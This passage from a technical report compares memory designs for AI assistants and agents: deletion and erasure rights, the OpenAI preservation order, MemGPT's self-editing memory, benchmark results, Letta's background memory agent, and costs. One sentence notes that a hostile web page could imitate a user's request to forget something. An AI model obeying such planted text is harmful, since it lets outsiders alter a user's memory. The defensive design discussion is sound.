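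Erasure was easier with Claude's older daily summary, which Anthropic says dropped deleted conversations within 24 hours. The topics that replaced it for most users remain after a chat expires or the user deletes it. To remove them, the user has to delete each topic or reset the whole memory. People who clear their chat history may reasonably assume that the facts in it are gone.

Deleting the right notes requires a link from each note to its source. Suppose a user mentions their diabetes in chat 1, and the assistant's memory writer saves "The user has diabetes." If the note includes the chat number, the software can find and remove it when the user deletes chat 1. Otherwise, the software has to guess the note's source from its wording. A note may also have several sources. If the user mentioned the diabetes again in chat 5, somebody has to decide whether that is enough reason to keep the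 note. The user may have deleted chat 1 to remove any record of the diabetes, and forgotten that chat 5 mentions it too.

Links to the original source still don't cover later copies. In chat 2, the assistant reads the note and writes, "Since you have diabetes, here are some low-sugar desserts." When the user deletes chat 1, the software removes the note, but the memory writer may save the diagnosis again the next time it reads chat 2, just as agents' old records can bring back a deleted rule. If the software also tracked which notes the model had read in each chat, as suggested earlier for faulty rules, it could hide the assistant's sentence about desserts from the memory writer or warn the user that chat 2 repeats the diagnosis.

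A system doesn't need the links if it rebuilds its memory from the remaining chats. Claude's older summary may have worked roughly like this, although Anthropic doesn't describe the process in detail. The rebuild must not use the previous summary, or the deleted fact can carry over into the new one. In the notation used earlier, M(t+1) must not depend on M(t). Rebuilding also takes more computing power than removing one note, and it doesn't help with the dessert recipes in chat 2.

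### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, an American court temporarily stopped OpenAI from deleting much of what its users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

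On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it would delete at users' request or to comply with privacy laws. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use through OpenAI's API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and developers with contracts under which OpenAI kept no data. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. In October, the court approved the parties' agreement to end the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

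For about four and a half months, pressing "delete" in these products removed a chat from the user's view while OpenAI kept a copy. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American court order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might have applied, but it's doubtful that it covers the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

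### Privacy and evidence

Deleting an assistant's memory has benefits besides privacy. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when an AI system no longer needs it. This keeps the system from leaking private data and from reusing dangerous queries or the results of tools it ran in earlier sessions. Deleting an entry also prevents it from misleading the model or being stolen by an intruder.

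But deletion also removes evidence of what a model read. Suppose an assistant gives a user dangerous dietary advice in March because its memory wrongly lists no allergies, and somebody deletes the entry in April. An investigator who has only the transcript can't tell whether the model ignored a recorded allergy or had no record of it. The court's order might not have settled this, because it concerned outputs, and a log of outputs may not show which memories the model read.

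OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. That evidence would help with a complaint made the following week, but not with a lawsuit a year later. In Claude's business versions, Anthropic logs when an administrator turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not when individual members edit their memories.

Part of the conflict disappears if the memory store refuses every deletion that comes from the model and carries out those that come from the user, much as DeChant proposed. The right to erasure belongs to the person the data are about, not to the assistant. This works only if the user's request bypasses the model, as it does when they delete a memory in the settings. If they ask the assistant to forget something during a chat, the model interprets the request, and a hostile web page could try to imitate such a request.

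After a deletion, the log can keep a marker with no personal content, showing that an entry existed and was removed following a verified request. The EDPB describes something similar, a transaction that has lost its meaning but can still be used to check the rest of the chain. With this marker, an investigator could see that an entry is missing and who was entitled to remove it, but could no longer find out what the model had read.

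## MemGPT: what an agent loses without self-editing memory

If a model can't edit its memory, someone else has to make even useful changes, such as updating a user's address after a move. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design that lets the model make such changes itself. At the time, GPT-4's context window held 8,192 tokens, or about 140 short messages. To work around this limit, the design borrows a technique from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine has.

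### How MemGPT edits its memory

MemGPT's prompt begins with fixed instructions that explain the memory functions. The next part, called the working context, is a small block of text that the model can edit. It holds key facts about the user and the agent's persona. The rest is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older ones.

Two larger stores sit outside the prompt, and the model can search both. The software copies every message into one, called recall storage, and the model can save longer texts in the other, called archival storage. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the software warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages from the queue, and the model writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages.

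Suppose the working context contains "Lives at 12 Mill Lane" and the user writes "I've moved to 8 Park Street."

1. The software adds the message to the queue, copies it to recall storage and runs the model.
2. The model outputs a request to replace the old address in the working context with the new one.
3. The software checks that the request is valid and carries it out.
4. It adds the result to the prompt, or an error message if, for example, the block is full.
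5. If the model asked for another turn, the software runs it again at once, so it can reply to the user.

The working context now contains only the new address, but recall storage still has every message about the old one. MemGPT therefore already combines read-only instructions, a self-edited block and a growing raw record. Restricting write access removes the self-edited block and the model's own archive.

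An agent can easily miss facts stored outside its prompt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes "memory blindness", in which the agent has no indication that a fact exists in the archive, so it never searches for it.

With MemGPT, GPT-4 answered 92.5% of questions about earlier conversations correctly, compared with 32.1% without it. This result is now dated, and it did not measure self-editing, because MemGPT could search the full conversations while the baseline received only a summary that left out details. The five sessions had about a dozen messages each, or roughly 3,000 tokens in total at the paper's own estimate of 50 tokens per message, so the full text would have fitted into GPT-4's window.

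### When a fact changes

In an append-only store, the user's move leaves two entries:

- 14 January: The user lives at 12 Mill Lane.
- 3 September: The user lives at 8 Park Street.

In October, the user asks the assistant to order a sofa "to my place". A search for the home address retrieves both entries, and the model has to pick by date. This is easy if the prompt includes the dates and nothing else has happened. But if the user complained on 20 September about a plumber's bill for Mill Lane, the newest entry mentions the old address. And if the September entry records a move planned for November, the newest address isn't right yet. The store needs the date a fact becomes true as well as the date it was recorded.

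A self-editing agent avoids this choice by replacing the old address, but without the raw record it can't fill in a form that asks where the user lived in March. In Letta, the platform that grew out of MemGPT, setting a block's value replaces the whole text. If two processes edit the block at the same time, the last write overwrites the other, so a process that started from an older copy could bring Mill Lane back.

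Read-only memory would keep supplying the Mill Lane address until somebody changed the entry. Human-curated memory suits addresses well, because people rarely move, know when they have, and can check one line in a few seconds. It suits a kitchen renovation less well, because the plan may change twice a week.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested memory systems on 56 series of sessions, each of which established a fact and later updated or challenged it. For every memory system, the same model then answered questions about the current value, the old value and who had said what, using what that system gave it.

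| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 88.8% |
| Only the relevant sessions, picked in advance | 93.3% |
| Sessions found by search | 68.3% |
| Sessions found by search, with dates and order | 68.8% |
| Entries from six systems that maintain their own memory | 41.5% to 88.4% |

Adding dates to the search made almost no difference, but supplying exactly the right sessions raised accuracy by about 25 points. Finding the evidence was the harder part, since the model could usually identify which version applied once it had the evidence. Two of the six maintained memories, A-MEM and Cognee, did better than search, and the other four did worse. These systems differ in much more than their write rules, but their mixed results show that updating entries does not guarantee better answers.

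Search can also rank an outdated entry above its replacement. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a test of five memory systems, none of which enforced every withdrawal of a fact. Two could return a withdrawn record along with its replacement, though one could do so only with its default filter overridden. Both systems ranked the withdrawn record first.

LongMemEval, a common benchmark for chat assistants, includes questions about updated knowledge. Ding and Wu object that benchmarks of this kind mainly score the final answer, so a system that overwrites facts too readily can get the same score as one that keeps outdated facts. Letta's own benchmark tests editing more directly. Letta says it puts facts into a memory block, sends the agent a contradicting fact, and asks a question that requires the new one. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did consistently well on Letta's memory tests.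 But the benchmark compares models under one memory design, so it doesn't test whether an append-only block would have done worse.

*User as Code*, a 2026 paper on a memory system for personal agents, comes closer to comparing write rules. In the developers' own tests on 300 questions about long conversations from LoCoMo, another memory benchmark, an append-only list of facts scored 75.7%, while a structured profile that the system overwrote as it went scored 65.7%. Keeping the append-only facts and periodically rebuilding the profile from them scored 78.0%.

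The list and the overwritten profile also differ in format, so the ten-point gap between them isn't due to the write rule alone. Comparing the two profiles is fairer, and in that comparison the append-only facts added 12.3 points. On 40 scenarios that called for proactive help, the rebuilt profile scored 67.5% and the plain list 37.5%. An assistant may therefore need an up-to-date summary to help proactively, even if the list is nearly as good for answering questions.

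### When a task outgrows the context window

An agent on a long research task has to record what it has already tried. It can't save this to read-only memory, so it stops or starts over once its context is full. A person could approve each progress note, but an agent that writes one every few minutes would spend most of its time waiting. An append-only log is more practical because the software can save every message without approval.

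Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, compared this kind of log with a MemGPT-style memory. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train five copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks, one for each design they tested. Each copy had a context window of 32,768 tokens. In their own design, GrepMem, the model summarizes its work when the context fills up, and the software keeps a complete log that the model can search for words or text patterns.

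The table shows accuracy in percent after training. In the research test, the agent investigated three questions at once. In the other two tests shown, it received up to 968,000 tokens of records before getting the questions.

| Design | Research | Exact values | Service logs | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, stops when the context is full | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Old tool results hidden | 34.8 | 20.7 | 6.6 | 30.3 |
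| Summary only | 38.1 | 13.9 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 39.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Summary and append-only log (GrepMem) | 46.9 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 66.4 |

GrepMem's average was ten points higher than the MemGPT-style agent's, but about nine tenths of that lead comes from the service-log test. Many of that test's questions require counting the entries that meet some condition, and GrepMem's search tool can count matching lines. The lead averages 1.3 points on the other four tests. The MemGPT-style agent could also search its full message history, so the two designs differ in their search tools as well as in what the model may edit.

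The two tests left out of the table asked about recorded runs of other agents. Every design except the first scored between 44.5% and 46.4% on them. Yang and colleagues suggest that many of these questions were about causes and changes, which a summary can preserve.

The research result is also less clear than it looks. Before training, the summary-only agent scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%. Training lowered the first score and raised the second, reversing their order. The paper's margins of error don't cover variation between training runs, so some of this reversal may be due to chance.

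A model using GrepMem still writes. In the research test, the agent replaced its working context with a new summary about 25 times per attempt. The experiment is good evidence that a long-running agent can work without editing its records if it has a good search tool, but it doesn't show that the agent can work without notes of its own.

Anthropic reports that combining its memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results from the prompt, improved performance on an internal set of complex search tasks by 39%. Context editing alone improved it by 29%. If both are relative gains, adding the memory tool to context editing raised performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). AI Engineer, a conference organiser, points out that Anthropic's announcement gives no baseline score, sample size or exact scoring method. It also doesn't compare the tool with an append-only or read-only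 version.

The agent doing the work doesn't have to keep the record itself. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent maintains a memory bank and decides when to remind the first one of something. This improved results in all three areas of a simulated customer service benchmark. Reminders without a memory bank were less reliable, and in the airline tasks the agent did worse with them than with no reminders.

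### When an agent learns how to do something

The third use of self-editing is learning procedures, such as starting Redis before the API tests. A read-only memory can contain the procedure from the start if somebody already knows it. A developer adds it to a human-curated file after the agent gets it wrong. Both fail when nobody is watching the agent, or when it finds a better method that no person has noticed. An append-only memory can record the discovery, but it also keeps every earlier, worse version of the procedure.

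*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues, without measurements, that "append-only memory rots" because duplicates, stale advice and contradictions pile up and spoil retrieval. It proposes that software decide whether to add, merge, replace or reject each new lesson.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) does report a measurement, from agents that can share lessons between users. On a coding benchmark with a Qwen model, agents without access to the shared lessons scored 2.0 points lower with append-only memory than with editable memory (p = 0.002). The append-only shared pool also grew larger and more repetitive, but its writer couldn't read the existing entries, so it had no way to avoid repeating them. Hidden notes caused the same problem in the puzzle experiment described earlier.

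*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) removed parts of an agent's memory one at a time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the procedures the agent had written lowered its scores on two long tasks to 8.7 and 9.0, while removing its stored images instead lowered them to 8.0 and 8.3. The scores had a spread of 0.6 to 1.0, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain, but the agent's own procedures seem to have helped somewhat.

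In ordinary software work, the benefit is harder to find. Across the 8,000 coding attempts that Xu and colleagues examined, success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the rate without it, which is less than the variation between repeated runs without memory. They also cite VibeMemBench, a benchmark built from tasks where past experience had helped before. Even there, memory failed to beat no memory in eleven of twelve pairings. If memory doesn't help an agent, a developer loses nothing by restricting who can write to it. But most of these tasks come with the code and its tests, while a personal assistant can't look up a user's habits in a repository.

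### Models trained to manage their memory

Most of the agents described so far had instructions about memory but no training in it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists several systems, including Memory-R1 and AgeMem, in which a model learns from feedback when to write, revise and forget. If training made models good at this, accuracy would be a weaker reason to restrict them.

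So far the results are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training helped GrepMem, which learned to search an unchangeable log, more than the MemGPT-style agent, which learned to edit its notes. GrepMem's average rose from 60.5% to 66.4%, and the MemGPT-style agent's rose from 54.1% to 56.3%.

*MINTEval* (2026) tested memory systems on information that keeps changing. Two of them, AtomMem and Mem-α, could insert, modify or delete entries, but they mostly inserted. They often treated a small revision as new information and stored it beside the old version. Even with full write access, such a system could end up storing both a user's old address and the new one. The paper also found that MemAgent, which learned to update its memory through reinforcement learning, did better when it read a long text in fewer, larger pieces and so made fewer updates, which means training evidently hadn't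 removed the harm from repeated rewriting.

### Letta's second agent

In April 2025, MemGPT's developers split the agent's work between two agents in Letta's *Sleep-time Compute*. The primary agent answers the user's messages and can search old conversations, but it can no longer edit the memory blocks in its prompt. A second agent edits them in the background.

Letta gave practical reasons for moving memory management to a background agent. An agent that manages its memory during a conversation responds more slowly, and using memory tools alongside other tools may make it less reliable. Notes added bit by bit also tend to become messy. A background agent can run more slowly, so Letta suggests giving it a stronger model than the primary agent's. The announcement reports gains on mathematics problems from letting a model think in advance, but it doesn't compare the two designs on a user's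 memories.

In this report's terms, the second agent is a separate summarizer. If it hasn't run before the next conversation, that conversation may start with the old address, as with Claude's daily summary. The primary agent can still search for the message about the move.

Letta has since returned editing to the main agent. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes agents that save lessons as they work and background helpers that later review conversations and tidy the notes. The notes are files under version control, so earlier text stays in the history after each edit. An optional setting has the agent review proposed changes before they take effect, but this isn't human curation because the user isn't asked.

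### What each design costs

| Design | Cost of writing | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | Model calls during the task | Low for notes in the prompt, higher for searches |
| Separate summarizer | Model calls in the background | Low for a short summary |
| Human-curated | Somebody's time for every entry | The file's text in every session |
| Read-only | Somebody's time at the start and for each update | The same text in every session |
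| Append-only log | Almost nothing | Searches, which can add up |

On the two tests with long streams of records, GrepMem used 29% as many tokens as the MemGPT-style agent. But on one of the tests about recorded runs, it searched its log about 19 times per run and used 2.3 times as many tokens as the summary-only agent, and scored only 0.9 points higher.

A developer could also skip memory and put the whole history into every prompt. Let W be the cost of building a memory, L the cost per turn of reading the full history, and r the cost per turn of reading the memory. The memory pays for itself after

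W / (L − r)

turns. *When Evidence Changes* cites an estimate of about ten turns for a history of 100,000 tokens. That estimate assumes that the software writes the memory once. If a model rewrites it after every session, the developer pays part of W again each time, and a user who sends two messages a day may never reach the point where it saves money.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to isolate the effect of write access for a personal assistant. Yang and colleagues held the model and training fixed, but they tested long tasks rather than a personal assistant and changed the search tool along with the write rule. *User as Code* used personal conversations but changed the format of the memory. Letta's benchmark varies the model, and Anthropic's figures compare results with and without the memory tool.

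A proper test would give the same assistant the same year of conversations under each design, with the same retrieval method and token limit, and vary only the rule for changing entries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a related control, which compares an agent that keeps its memory with an identical one whose memory is reset. The test questions would have to cover facts that have changed, old facts that still matter, and things the user never said.

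Until someone runs such a test, the case for self-editing is strongest where an agent works alone for hours or where facts change faster than a person would update them. Even there, the evidence more clearly supports letting the model write new notes than letting it erase old ones. The test would also have to run long enough to detect a late decline. In the puzzle experiment, agents that managed their own notes improved at first and declined later, so a test that stopped after a few weeks of conversations could make the wrong design look better.
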